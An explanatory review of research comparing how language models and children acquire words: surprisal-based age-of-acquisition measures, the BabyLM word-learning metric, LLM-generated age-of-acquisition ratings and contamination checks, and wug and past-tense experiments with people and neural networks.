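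The cutoff can matter more in other studies. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) calls the quantity "neural age of acquisition" and averages it over cutoffs from 50 to 95 per cent. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025) note in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* that the choice of cutoff made an important difference in the 2024 paper. However, that paper used the measure to compare how fast a model learns words under different kinds of training, and a model can learn words faster without learning them in a more childlike order.

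### What predicts the order

Chang and Bergen then tested which properties of a word predicted its AoA in the models and in children. The table shows each property's effect after accounting for the others. "Function words" are words such as "if" and "which" that mainly serve a grammatical purpose.

| Property | Four language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier in all four | Earlier |
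| Occurs in longer sentences | Later in three, no clear effect in the left-to-right LSTM | Later |
| More letters | Earlier in all four | Later |
| More concrete | No clear effect | Earlier |
| Word class | Left-to-right models: nouns and function words after verbs and adjectives. Others: no clear effect | Nouns before verbs and adjectives, function words last |
| Variation explained by all five | 92 to 95 per cent | 43 per cent |

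Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in the models' AoAs and about 1 per cent in the children's.

That 1 per cent is a little misleading, because within a single class of words, frequency is strongly related to when children learn them. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) counted how often 225 Spanish nouns from the CDI occurred in recordings of adults talking to young children. The more often adults used a noun, the earlier children said it (Spearman's ρ = −0.59). The relation disappears in the full English vocabulary largely because function words are both very common and learned late. "If" is more frequent in speech to children than 90 per cent of the checklist words, yet it is among the last they produce. By contrast, nearly all of the first words that the four models learned were function words or pronouns.

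The effect of word length is odd, since these models have no information about how many letters a word has. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which would make their contexts more varied and harder to learn. Short words are also easier for a child to pick out and pronounce, which may outweigh the difficulty of their having more meanings.

The learning curves help explain why frequency dominates. Chang and Bergen compared the models' predictions throughout training with how often each token occurs overall and how often it occurs next to its neighbours. All four models' predictions first moved towards the overall frequencies, then towards the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, and only later became more refined.

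A model at the first of these stages has already passed the cutoff for common words. If "for" makes up 1 per cent of the text, a model that gives it a probability of 1 per cent everywhere has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, well below the cutoff of 9.65, without having learned anything about where "for" belongs. At the same stage, a word that occurs once in a million tokens has a surprisal of about 20 bits, which is worse than random guessing. This is why the surprisal of "lollipop" rose before it fell. Part of the frequency effect therefore comes from how the method defines learning.

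Another objection is that the models and the children had very different input. The models trained on 852 million tokens of books and encyclopedia articles, with an average sentence length of about 15 tokens. In CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversations with children, the average is 4.5. Words common in conversations with children, such as "yum", can be rare in Wikipedia. The frequencies of the checklist words in the two collections were only moderately correlated (*r* = 0.78 on a log scale), so a learner that acquired words strictly in order of frequency would have learned them in a different order from each collection.

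### Different text and different signs of learning

Ficarra and colleagues changed both the training text and the measure. They trained GPT-2 models on three collections: about 600 million words of books, Wikipedia and subtitles, the 100 million words of the BabyLM corpus, and the 29 million tokens of speech to children within that corpus. If the wrong kind of text had caused the mismatch, the models trained only on speech to children should have learned words in the most childlike order.

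They objected that the earlier measure looked at a word only in places where it occurs, so a model that gave "ball" a high probability in every sentence would do very well. Knowing a word also means knowing where it doesn't go, so they measured the model's probability for each word in three sets of contexts: those where the word occurs, those where it doesn't, and all contexts together. They did this in three ways for each set. The first used contexts from real text, the second weighted contexts by the model's own probabilities, and the third measured how far the model's probabilities were from those of Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta. This gives nine measures, including Chang and Bergen's.

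Some of the nine don't fall steadily during training, so they have no sensible halfway point. Ficarra and colleagues instead counted a word as learned when its value settled and stayed close to the neighbouring values on its curve. This dates the end of learning rather than its middle, so the study is not an exact repeat of the earlier one.

They compared the resulting ages of acquisition with those of English-speaking children for up to 305 words. Across all nine measures and three collections, every correlation was between −0.31 and 0.31, so none explained as much as 10 per cent of the variation. The strongest positive correlations came from the mixed BabyLM corpus, not from child-directed speech. That weakens the objection about input but doesn't refute it, because the collection of child-directed speech was also much the smallest. On that collection, up to half the words failed to settle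 under a strict criterion.

For the children, the best single predictor was concreteness, which explained 26 per cent of the variation, followed by word class with 20 per cent. Frequency explained 0.4 per cent. For the models trained on the largest collection, frequency explained 61 per cent of the variation in the original surprisal measure. These models also learned concrete words later than abstract ones, the reverse of the children's pattern. Chang and Bergen had found no such effect once they controlled for frequency. Concrete words are rarer in their corpus (*r* = −0.64), so frequency probably explains the reversal.

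A child who hears "ball" is often looking at a ball, and may want it. A model trained only on text has no such context, so the obvious next experiment is to add visual input. Ficarra and colleagues cite work by Chengxu Zhuang and others in which models trained on more than text learned words in a more human-like way. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) keeps the learning curve and the cutoff, but shows the model the scene before and after an action, then measures the surprisal of a verb or object.

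### Using surprisal to predict children's ages

Eva Portelance and her co-workers have used language models differently. They compute each word's surprisal in speech to children with a fully trained model, then test whether that surprisal helps predict when children start saying the word. A model can be useful here even if its own learning, including the order in which it learned words, was nothing like a child's.

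*Predicting Age of Acquisition in Early Word Learning Using Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that average surprisal from an LSTM trained on child-directed speech predicted well when children learn function words and predicates (mostly verbs and adjectives). *Does surprisal affect word learning?* extended the test to seven languages, controlling for frequency, concreteness and sentence length. Children learned predicates later when those words were harder to predict from context, but this was not true of nouns. Portelance, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Age of Acquisition for Children's Early Vocabulary in Five Languages*, used both LSTMs and n-gram models, which predict a word from only the last few words. Ficarra and colleagues, whose own results were discouraging, accept that surprisal improves the prediction. They see no conflict because the 2023 study used surprisal at the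 end of training, while they used the order of learning.

The Spanish study is consistent with the result for nouns. Portillo López computed surprisals from three models trained mostly on adult text, both in a fixed sentence ("mum picked up the ...") and in real utterances to children. All six sets of surprisals correlated with age of acquisition, between 0.14 and 0.31, so children did tend to learn the less predictable nouns later. But word frequency and length alone explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition, and adding surprisal explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Less predictable nouns are also rarer, which accounts for most of the raw correlation.

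Surprisal from one of the same models, mGPT, did predict how long 45 Chilean adults looked at each word in a text, beyond the effects of frequency and length. It still did so when the model was given only the previous three words. A model's fit to adult reading is therefore weak evidence about how children learn, even within one study and one language.

Children also differ in what they hear, and an average over many households may hide the relation. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used recordings made from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking homes. They trained separate models on each family's transcripts, which ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens, and other models on all 2.8 million tokens combined. The families also filled in CDI forms about every three months.

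Feng and colleagues report in their abstract that the models' probabilities for individual words correlate with children's learning of them. They also compared regressions that predicted age of acquisition from concreteness, word class and either word frequency or model surprisal. They scored each regression with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. However, no regression with surprisal beat the one with frequency, whether the surprisals came from the family models, the pooled model or a model trained on 24.5 million words of CHILDES.

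Feng and colleagues also did not test whether a model trained on one child's input predicts that child's vocabulary better than a model trained on another child's input, because they computed one AoA per word from the families' forms combined. The test would have been hard to run with only 1,000 tokens for some children.

### How BabyLM scores word learning

The first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, used Portelance's approach in an optional task, which seven of the 31 teams tried. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the task converted a model's average surprisals into predicted ages and measured how many months off they were on average. An error in months is hard to judge without knowing how much the ages vary. The Spanish nouns' ages have a standard deviation of 2.7 months, so a program that gave every noun the average age would be off by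 only about two months on average.

The 2025 edition switched to Chang and Bergen's learning curves. According to Yang and colleagues, the 2026 evaluation code estimates an AoA for each word from its surprisal across the checkpoints, discards words without a valid estimate, and computes the Pearson correlation between the remaining AoAs and the children's. The score is zero if fewer than three words have valid estimates or if the correlation's *p*-value is above 0.1. Otherwise the score is the correlation, which can be negative. The leaderboard multiplies the score by 100.

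The *p*-value is the probability that a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up by chance if the two sets of ages were unrelated. With *n* words, the smallest correlation that passes is

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where *t* comes from standard statistical tables and depends on *n*. For five words *t* is 2.353, so the correlation must be at least 2.353 / √(5.54 + 3) ≈ 0.81 in size.

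| Words with a valid estimate | Smallest correlation that counts |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.24 |
| 120 | 0.15 |
| 600 | 0.07 |

The number of valid words can be very small. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their carers, then fine-tuned six variants. Four of the seven models scored between −76.6 and −80.1 for word learning, and the other three scored zero. Taken at face value, the four negative scores would mean that a model trained only on such conversation learned words in almost the reverse of the order children do.

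Padovani and colleagues found that the calculation had used only one to five words, because the rest failed a condition on the parameters of the fitted sigmoid. Samples this small often produce large correlations by chance. With three words, two unrelated sets of ages have a correlation of 0.77 or more, positive or negative, about 44 per cent of the time. With five words, this happens about 13 per cent of the time. The four scores aren't independent either, since all the variants come from the same base model.

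None of the four would pass the 2026 rule. Even the strongest, −0.801, just misses the magnitude of 0.805 needed with five words, and with fewer words the correlation would have to be stronger. Padovani and colleagues don't mention a *p*-value, so the 2025 code probably had no such filter or a looser one. Scores from the two editions therefore aren't comparable, and a 2025 score near −80 should be given almost no weight.

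So many curves may fail partly because there are too few checkpoints in the right places. Chang and Bergen had about 200, most of them early in training, whereas a Strict-Small entry has 19, the first after a million words. By then a model has probably learned the overall frequencies of common words, so the steep early part of those words' curves is missing. A model trained on 10 million words may also hardly begin to learn the rare ones. In both cases the checkpoints cover only part of the S-shaped curve, which is how "for" got its absurd upper end of 156,753.5 bits.

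### What a zero means

In Yang and colleagues' extract from the September leaderboard, nine of the ten entries have a word-learning score of 0.00. The tenth, BabySteps, has −15.10, which makes its human-likeness average negative. The nine zeros come from six teams. Two of the zeros belong to Yang and colleagues' own models, which share 17 of their 18 checkpoints, so their scores could hardly have differed much.

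Yang and colleagues point out that a zero doesn't mean the model learned no words. It also doesn't mean that the measured correlation was zero. A model can score zero with two valid words, with ten valid words and a correlation of 0.5, or with 600 valid words and a correlation of 0.05. Only the third would be good evidence that the model's order is unrelated to the children's, but the published score is the same in all three cases. Reporting the number of valid words and the unfiltered correlation next to each score would show which case applies.

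The negative scores are more informative because they imply a minimum number of valid words. BabySteps needed valid estimates for at least about 120 words for its correlation of −0.151 to pass the test, far more than the handful that Padovani and colleagues found. In 2026, Meyer reported scores for eight models, three of them negative. The organisers' own GPT-2 baselines scored −11.58 in Strict and −12.15 in Strict-Small, which requires about 200 and 185 valid words. SubSegDeBERTa, one of the two models that learn how to split words during training, scored −20.47 in Strict, which requires at least 66. The other five models scored zero.

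Meyer concludes from these figures that the models' learning doesn't correlate with children's. That can't be quite right for the three negative scores, because the rule would have set them to zero if they had been indistinguishable from chance. Of the 18 scores in the two papers, four are negative and none is positive. If the models' order were unrelated to the children's, about one score in ten should pass the test by luck, and half of those should be positive. The sample is small, but it suggests a weak tendency for models to learn words in the opposite order from children. That would fit Chang and Bergen's results, since their models learned function words first and children learn them last.

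The rule also lets a contest entry whose learning curves are too poor to fit rank above one with clean curves and a weak negative correlation, because the first scores zero and the second scores below zero. Nine of the ten entries in the September extract therefore outscored the organisers' baseline on word learning, though none of them has shown that it learns words more like a child than the baseline does.

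## Can models estimate the age at which people learn a word?

Large language models can usually estimate the age at which people learn a word to within about three years. For 17,680 English words, the ages given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correlated at 0.82 with adults' own estimates. This task has little to do with the order in which a model itself learns words. To estimate an age, a model can draw on anything people have written about children, schools and words, possibly including the published ratings that researchers use to check its answers.

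### What adults recall and what schoolchildren know

An age-of-acquisition (AoA) rating is an adult's estimate of the age at which they learned a word. The standard English set comes from *Age-of-acquisition ratings for 30,000 English words* (Kuperman, Stadthagen-Gonzalez and Brysbaert, 2012). Raters recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, typed the age at which they would first have understood each word if someone had used it in front of them, even if they couldn't read or write it then. The researchers averaged at least 18 estimates for each of 30,121 nouns, verbs and adjectives. The averages correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 with three earlier sets of ratings.

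Few people remember when they learned a word like "spaghetti", so raters must often infer an age from how familiar or childish the word feels. Smolík and Filip (2022) warn that such ratings might reflect adult language more than children's learning. The ratings do correlate strongly with the logarithm of word frequency (*r* = −0.685), sharing 47 per cent of their variation. That share was about 1 per cent for the toddler vocabulary in the previous section, but the comparison is imperfect because Kuperman's list leaves out function words and covers words learned from infancy to adulthood.

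Testing children directly avoids relying on adults' memories of when they learned a word. Starting in the 1960s, Dale and O'Rourke showed written words to US schoolchildren, who had to pick the right meaning from four options. They assigned a word to a school grade when 67 to 80 per cent of at least 200 children knew it. *Test-based Age-of-Acquisition norms for 44 thousand English word meanings* (Brysbaert and Biemiller, 2017) turned these results into norms that correlate at 0.757 with Kuperman's ratings.

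The tests began at grade 4, when children are nine or ten, so the results don't show which of the words that toddlers know children learn first. Guessing also inflates the scores. If children who didn't know a word chose at random among four options, a score of 67 per cent would mean that only about 56 per cent knew it.

### How researchers ask a model for a rating

The usual method is to give the model nearly the same instructions that the human raters received. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, did this with GPT-4 and the Glasgow norms, for which university students rated age of acquisition from 1 to 7. Each point on the scale covers two years, except 7, which means 13 or older. Trott asked GPT-4 for an age and converted its answer to that scale.

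Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend stating the scale in the prompt, defining the property if the model might misinterpret it, and requesting only a number. They also recommend a separate request for each word, because earlier words in a conversation affect later ratings. Including examples of words at each end of the scale can keep a model's answers from clustering in the middle, but the examples also influence the answers.

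The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it draws answers according to their probabilities. When researchers can see the probabilities, they can also average the possible answers, weighted by probability. If a model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, the weighted average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3, which is more precise than the most probable answer, 4.

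In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) gave four models lists of 78 words at temperature 1, shuffled the lists ten times, and averaged the ten ratings of each word. Setting the temperature to 0 changed the correlations with human ratings by less than 0.01. Most of the variation between runs came from the other words on the list.

### How closely the ratings match

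The largest English comparison is by Green, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*. They used Kuperman's wording and added two questions, asking at what age people could first read a word and first spell it. For Spanish, Reviriego Vasallo, Haro Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Combining the power of large language models with finetuning*, compared GPT-4o mini's estimates with average human ratings. Both teams also fine-tuned a model on 2,000 human ratings. In the English study, the model estimated the age for a training word, and the team then used the human rating to adjust the model's weights so that its next answers would be closer to the human ratings.

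| Study | Model | Words | Human ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | GPT-4 | 379 ambiguous English words, with the meaning specified | Glasgow norms | 0.72 |
| Green and colleagues | GPT-4o | 9,937 English words with Kuperman ratings under 10 | New reading ages | 0.67 |
| Green and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same 9,937 | New writing ages | 0.70 |
| Green and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same 9,937 | Kuperman ratings | 0.73 |
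| Green and colleagues | GPT-4o | 17,680 English words of all ages | Kuperman ratings | 0.82 |
| Green and colleagues | GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | The same 17,680 | Kuperman ratings | 0.89 |
| Reviriego Vasallo and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Spanish words | Average ratings | 0.75 |
| Reviriego Vasallo and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | Spanish words | Average ratings | 0.85 |

The rise from 0.73 to 0.82 with Kuperman's ratings comes from the choice of words, since the model and prompt were the same. Putting words in order is easier when they range from "mother" to "macroeconomics" than when people learn all of them before age ten.

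The highest correlation a model can reach with human ratings depends on how reliable the ratings are. Researchers often estimate reliability by splitting the raters into two random groups and correlating the groups' averages. This correlation was 0.895 for a recent Russian set (Grigoriev, Sugonyaev and colleagues, discussed below), and Kuperman's ratings have a reliability of about 0.9. Two measures can correlate at most at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A perfectly consistent model could therefore reach √0.9, or about 0.95, with Kuperman's ratings, while a second, equally noisy set of human ratings could reach only 0.9. The fine-tuned model's 0.89 is about as good as a second human study would be.

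Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) list age of acquisition among the properties that models need fine-tuning to estimate, while Green and colleagues consider fine-tuning optional in English. The English gain of 0.07 is hard to interpret because the team had to switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 between the two measurements, and also asked for all three ages in one prompt instead of three. In Spanish, fine-tuning closed the whole gap between the model and the human raters, who agreed with one another at 0.85. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) also found that GPT-4o-mini's German estimates were good and improved with fine-tuning.

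### Errors that a correlation hides

A correlation is not affected by constant differences, so a model that added five years to every human rating would still score a perfect 1. Green and colleagues therefore also measured the differences in years. On average, GPT-4o's reading ages were 0.98 years too high and its writing ages 0.78 years too high. With Kuperman's wording the average error was only −0.07 years, but the errors for single words were larger. About 95 per cent of them should fall within a range 6.38 years wide, or roughly three years either way.

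GPT-4o also gives some ages far more often than others, although the prompt allowed decimals. Green and colleagues used it to estimate ages for 6,183 familiar words that Kuperman's list lacks. It placed 1,324 of them in the age-13 group and only two, "cyberbullying" and "Facebook", in the age-14 group. In Kuperman's ratings, the age-13 group has 3,600 words and the age-14 group has 2,854. Picking words for a particular age from the model's list will therefore give a distorted selection.

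Fine-tuning introduced another distortion. With Kuperman's wording, the fine-tuned model never gave an age above 16, while the human averages go up to 21. Green and colleagues find it hard to explain why the model's estimates for "snarky", "sagacity" and "amylase" were about five years too low. The limit of 16 must account for part of the error, because people rated all three words above 16.

The human ratings for two other words may be out of date. Kuperman's raters put "app" at 18.3 years and "Twitter" at 18.1, while the fine-tuned model gave 10 and 12. Twitter was about six years old when the ratings came out, so the adults who rated it could not have learned it as children.

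### Had the models already seen the answers?

The most obvious worry is contamination, where a model's training text contains the data used to test it. Brysbaert (2012) gave the address where anyone could download Kuperman's ratings in *age-of-acquisition norms for over 50 thousand English words*, a message to a linguistics mailing list. The ratings had been online for more than a decade when OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

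Green and colleagues controlled for contamination by collecting 790,024 estimates of reading and writing ages themselves and testing GPT-4o before they put the estimates online. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.70, only slightly below the 0.73 for Kuperman's published ratings. They conclude that they ruled out contamination.

That conclusion is too strong, because the new ratings aren't independent of Kuperman's. They correlate with his at 0.82 for reading and 0.84 for writing, and the team had rejected submissions that correlated with his at less than 0.25. A model that had memorised Kuperman's list could have reproduced his ratings with a year added to each, and its estimates would have correlated at about 0.8 with the unpublished data.

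The better evidence against memorisation is that GPT-4o's estimates had a correlation of only 0.73 with the published ratings, whereas reciting them would have given one near 1. Exposure to the list may still have helped less directly. Green and colleagues suggest it as a reason why the average age was almost exactly right with Kuperman's wording but a year too high for reading.

Kello and colleagues looked for signs that models were recalling published data on 11 properties of 390 words, including age of acquisition. They invited decimal answers so that the models could reproduce the published averages, but the models mostly gave whole or half numbers. The models were also poor at estimating how many milliseconds people take to start reading a word aloud, although researchers have published such times for decades. Their estimates explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the human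 times, while four simple properties of the words explained 34 per cent. These results count against word-for-word recall, but published norms could still have influenced the models' general estimates of which words people learn early or late.

Searching a model's training text would show directly whether it contained the norms, but outsiders can't do this for the models in the table above, which are all closed. They can instead use norms that are newer than the model. *Subjective age of acquisition norms for 30,849 Russian words*, by Grigoriev, Sugonyaev and colleagues, came out in August 2026. Earlier Russian sets were small, so most of its words would give a much cleaner test of models trained before then.

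### Do frequency and length carry the signal?

Word frequency alone can't easily account for a correlation of 0.82 between the model's ratings and Kuperman's human ratings. A model might do quite well by simply giving low ages to common, short words, since frequency has a correlation of −0.685 with Kuperman's ratings. But if the model's ratings and the human ones were related only through frequency, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with frequency, which can't exceed 0.685 because the model's own correlation with frequency can't be stronger than 1.

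This argument is only approximate because it uses two figures from different sets of words, assumes linear relationships and leaves out word length. A stricter check would be the partial correlation between the two sets of ratings, controlling for frequency and length. Green and colleagues used a less direct check, based on data from an online project in which people decided whether strings of letters were real words.

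Frequency and length explained 53.4 per cent of the variation in how fast people responded. Adding either Kuperman's human ratings or GPT-4o's ratings, obtained with the same wording, raised this to 55.0 per cent. For accuracy, frequency and length explained 28.8 per cent of the variation, which rose to 33.1 per cent with the human ratings and 32.7 per cent with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's ratings therefore explained variation beyond frequency and length, and nearly as much of it as the human ratings did.

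The extra information need not be about age, though. The team's frequency counts come from film subtitles and are an imperfect measure of how well people know a word. A model trained on far more text may have a better one. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlate at −0.67 with Kuperman's ages, so a model's age estimates could partly reflect how familiar words are rather than knowledge of childhood. The same may be true of the human raters' estimates.

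### Why good ratings don't require childlike learning

The word "potty" is rare in most text, so a model's surprisal for it may fall late in training. But the passages that contain it are largely about toddlers, and a model that has learned this can estimate that people learn the word young. (Kuperman's raters put it at 2.3 years.) The model's rating draws on information in the text about the word, while the learning curve that Chang and Bergen measured depends almost entirely on how often the word appears. Researchers also collect the ratings after training, so the order in which the model learned the words doesn't directly affect them.

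The parents' checklist also requires much more precise estimates, because children learn to say most of its words within a couple of years. Errors of up to three years could completely scramble the order of those words, but they matter much less on a list that runs from infancy to adulthood. A correlation of 0.82 across the longer age range therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o could put the checklist words in the right order.

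*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers had four models rate 695 words from the checklist on 21 properties, such as "babiness" (how strongly people associate a word with babies), and compared the ratings with the ages at which children actually begin to say the words. Adults' babiness ratings correlated with those ages at −0.29, and GPT-4o's at −0.52. Across the 21 properties, ratings from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to correlate more strongly with the ages than people's ratings did, even after the researchers controlled for concreteness and for frequency in speech to children.

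Hagihara and Miyazawa call this an overestimate, but they also suggest that the human ratings may be noisier. Noise seems a plausible explanation for babiness, because a rating that better predicts the ages at which children learn words is in that respect a better rating. It is a less plausible explanation for arousal, the intensity of emotion a word provokes. Adults' arousal ratings had almost no correlation with the ages (−0.03), whereas GPT-4o's correlated at −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's at +0.25. Noise in the human ratings can't explain why ratings from two models made by the same company correlate with age in opposite directions.

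## What have past-tense tests with invented verbs shown about people and neural networks?

A child who says "witches" may have memorised the plural, but a child who learns that a made-up bird is a "gutch" and calls two of them "gutches" must be using a pattern picked up from other words. Similar tests with invented verbs have shown that adults extend such patterns more subtly than a single "add -ed" rule would allow. Neural networks built only for inflection (changing a word's form to mark tense or number) now get nearly every real verb in their training data right, but their choices for invented verbs match people's only loosely.

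### The first wug test

Jean Berko introduced the method in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). She made up words that follow English sound patterns and put them on 27 picture cards. One card shows a birdlike animal, and then two of them. The experimenter reads out that the first is a "wug" and that now there is another one, and the child finishes the sentence "There are two ...". For the past tense, a card shows a man with a steaming pitcher on his head who "knows how to spow", and the child has to say what he did yesterday.

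Berko tested 33 children aged four and five at a preschool (14 of them on only half the inflection items), all 61 first-graders at a nearby school, and 12 college graduates. She counted a child's answer as correct if it matched what the adults said.

The regular English plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and "z" in "dogs", and it adds a syllable after a hissing sound, as in "glasses". The regular past tense ending sounds like "t" in "jumped" and "d" in "hugged", and it adds a syllable after a "t" or "d" sound, as in "melted".

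| Ending needed | Invented words, per cent correct | Real words, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, "s" or "z" sound | wugs 91, luns 86, tors 85, heafs 82, kras 79 | |
| Plural, extra syllable | tasses 36, gutches 36, kazhes 31, nizzes 28 | glasses 91 |
| Past, "t" or "d" sound | binged 78, glinged 77, ricked 73, spowed 52 | |
| Past, extra syllable | motted 33, bodded 31 | melted 73 |
| Past, vowel change | | rang 17 |

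Nearly all the children could say "glasses", but only about a third could say "tasses" as the plural of the invented word "tass", so most had learned the plural of "glass" without learning a pattern they could apply to a new word. Most wrong answers left the word unchanged, as in "one tass, two tass". First-graders did much better than preschoolers on "wugs" (97 per cent against 76) but not significantly better on any of the four invented plurals with an extra syllable.

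Sound alone can't explain why the children struggled to form the plural of "niz". Only 28 per cent said "nizzes", but 49 per cent managed the same sounds in "the niz's hat", and 48 per cent said "nazzes" when describing what a man who knows how to "naz" does every day.

The adults used the regular "-ed" ending less often than the children. Real verbs like "sing" and "cling" change their vowel in the past tense, and half the adults turned "bing" into "bang" or "bung", while three-quarters turned "gling" into "glang" or "glung". Of 86 children, one said "bang" and one said "glang". Few of the children even knew the real form "rang". A model that gives "binged" a high probability therefore behaves more like a six-year-old than an adult.

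### The past-tense debate

Berko's results suggested that speakers have rules in their heads. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged that idea with a neural network that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses without any explicit rules. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) explains that the network took in a fixed number of values, so Rumelhart and McClelland cut each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, which they called Wickelphones. "Cat" becomes start-k-a, k-a-t and a-t-end. They then broke the groups into features, such as whether a sound uses the vocal cords.

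A single layer of adjustable weights connected the features of the verb to the features of its past tense, and training changed the weights whenever the network got a feature wrong. Because the network produced features instead of a word, the researchers listed plausible past tenses for each test verb by hand, such as "broke" and "braked" for "break", and chose the one whose features were closest to the output. They trained and tested the network on the same 506 verbs, of which 98 were irregular.

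Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with what Hayes (2000), in *A Phonologist's View of the Past Tense Controversy*, describes as 121 pages of mostly critical commentary. Their main objections were these:

- **Accuracy.** They estimated that the network chose the right past tense for only about 67 per cent of verbs. Some of its errors were unlike children's, such as "ated" for "ate" and "pang" for "pinged".
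- **Representation.** Groups of three sounds don't always identify a word. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but both contain exactly the same set of groups. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups in common, although they contain the same four sounds.
- **Order of training.** Many psychologists believe that children first say "came", then go through a period of saying "comed", and finally return to "came". The network followed this course only because its makers trained it on irregular verbs first and then flooded it with regular ones. Children hear a steady mixture of the two.
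- **Strange words.** English speakers can form the past tense of an invented verb like "ploamph", which resembles no real verb. The network had nothing similar to work from.

Pinker and Prince thought that any network without symbolic rules would have similar problems. The debate led to three main accounts of how people form past tenses.

| Account | How people form regular past tenses | How people form irregular ones | Does the sound of a new verb affect how good its "-ed" form seems? |
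|---|---|---|---|
| One associative system | A network of learned associations | The same network | Yes |
| Rules plus memory | One general rule | Memory, which can also extend a pattern to similar verbs | No |
| Many competing rules | Many rules, some general and some narrow | Other rules of the same kind | Yes |

All three accounts allow "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling", because English has "fling" and "flung". Irregular forms therefore do little to distinguish the accounts, and the important evidence comes from regular forms. If one rule adds "-ed" to any verb regardless of its sound, the regular past tense should be about equally acceptable for all verbs.

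In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson list two other predictions of the rules-plus-memory account, that children should learn the regular ending suddenly and that brain damage should be able to disrupt the rule system on its own. They argue that a single network predicts the opposite in both cases.

### Rife, rifed and rofe

In *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (2002), the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes describe a computer model they built, which learns many competing rules for the past tense. From "fling" and "flung" it makes a rule that changes the vowel between "fl" and "ng", and from "wring" and "wrung" it makes a similar one. It then merges the two and keeps only what their contexts share, which gives a rule that changes the vowel after an "l" or "r" sound and before "ng". After repeating this over 4,253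 verbs, the model has a large set of rules, from very narrow ones to a general one that adds "-ed" to any verb.

The model scores each rule by its reliability, the number of verbs the rule gets right divided by the number it could apply to. A rule that works for 5 verbs out of 5 deserves less trust than one that works for 1,000 out of 1,000, so a statistical correction lowers the first rule's score from 1 to 0.825 and the second's from 1 to 0.999. To inflect an invented verb, the model applies every rule that fits and gives each resulting form the score of the best rule that produces it. In the earlier version that Hayes presented, "splinged" scored 0.913, "splung" 0.786 and "splang" 0.189.

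Some narrow rules for regular verbs score higher than the general one. For example, every English verb that ends in an "f", "s", "sh" or unvoiced "th" sound is regular. Albright and Hayes call such a context an island of reliability. If speakers have learned these islands, they should find "-ed" especially good on a new verb that ends in one of those sounds.

They used the model to choose 41 invented verbs of four kinds:

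| | An irregular form should sound good | No irregular form should sound good |
|---|---|---|
| **The regular form should sound especially good** | rife, bize, drice | blafe, wiss, nace |
| **The regular form should sound less good** | spling, gleed, fleep | gude, nold, trisk |

The invented verb "rife", which rhymes with "life", ends in "f", so the past tense "rifed" should sound good. "Rife" also resembles "drive" and "ride", so "rofe" is a reasonable alternative.

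In the first experiment, participants met the verb in a sentence about the exciting chance to rife, and then filled the gap in "My friend Sam ___ once, and he loved it." Most said "rifed", and a few said "rofe" or something else. A form's production probability is the share of participants who gave it. Kirov and Cotterell give the number of participants as 24, so a form that three people chose would have a production probability of 0.125. In the second experiment, participants rated "rifed", "rofe" and the other suggested forms from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

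People strongly preferred regular forms overall and liked irregular forms only when a verb resembled an existing irregular family. They also rated regular forms higher for verbs inside an island of reliability. The model's scores for the 41 verbs correlated with the ratings at *r* = 0.745 for regular forms and 0.570 for irregular ones, and with production probabilities at 0.695 and 0.333.

Regular and irregular forms need separate correlations with the human data because people nearly always prefer the regular form. A program that scored every regular form 1 and every irregular form 0 would have a high correlation across all forms combined, even though it gave every verb the same pair of scores.

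Competition from irregular forms might explain why the regular forms varied. For example, "splinged" might sound poor only because "splung" sounds so good. Albright and Hayes tested for this and found that such competition could not entirely explain the effect, so the result is a problem for the idea that one general rule makes all regular past tenses.

Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, also argue against accounts with no rules. Their model without rules judged a new past tense only by the verb's similarity to existing verbs. It missed patterns that depend on an abstract property, such as the class of sound a verb ends in, and it sometimes favoured an implausible form because of one very similar verb. This evidence is less decisive because it counts against their particular model. A neural network can learn classes of sounds, and supporters of a single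 network also expected regular forms to vary with a verb's sound.

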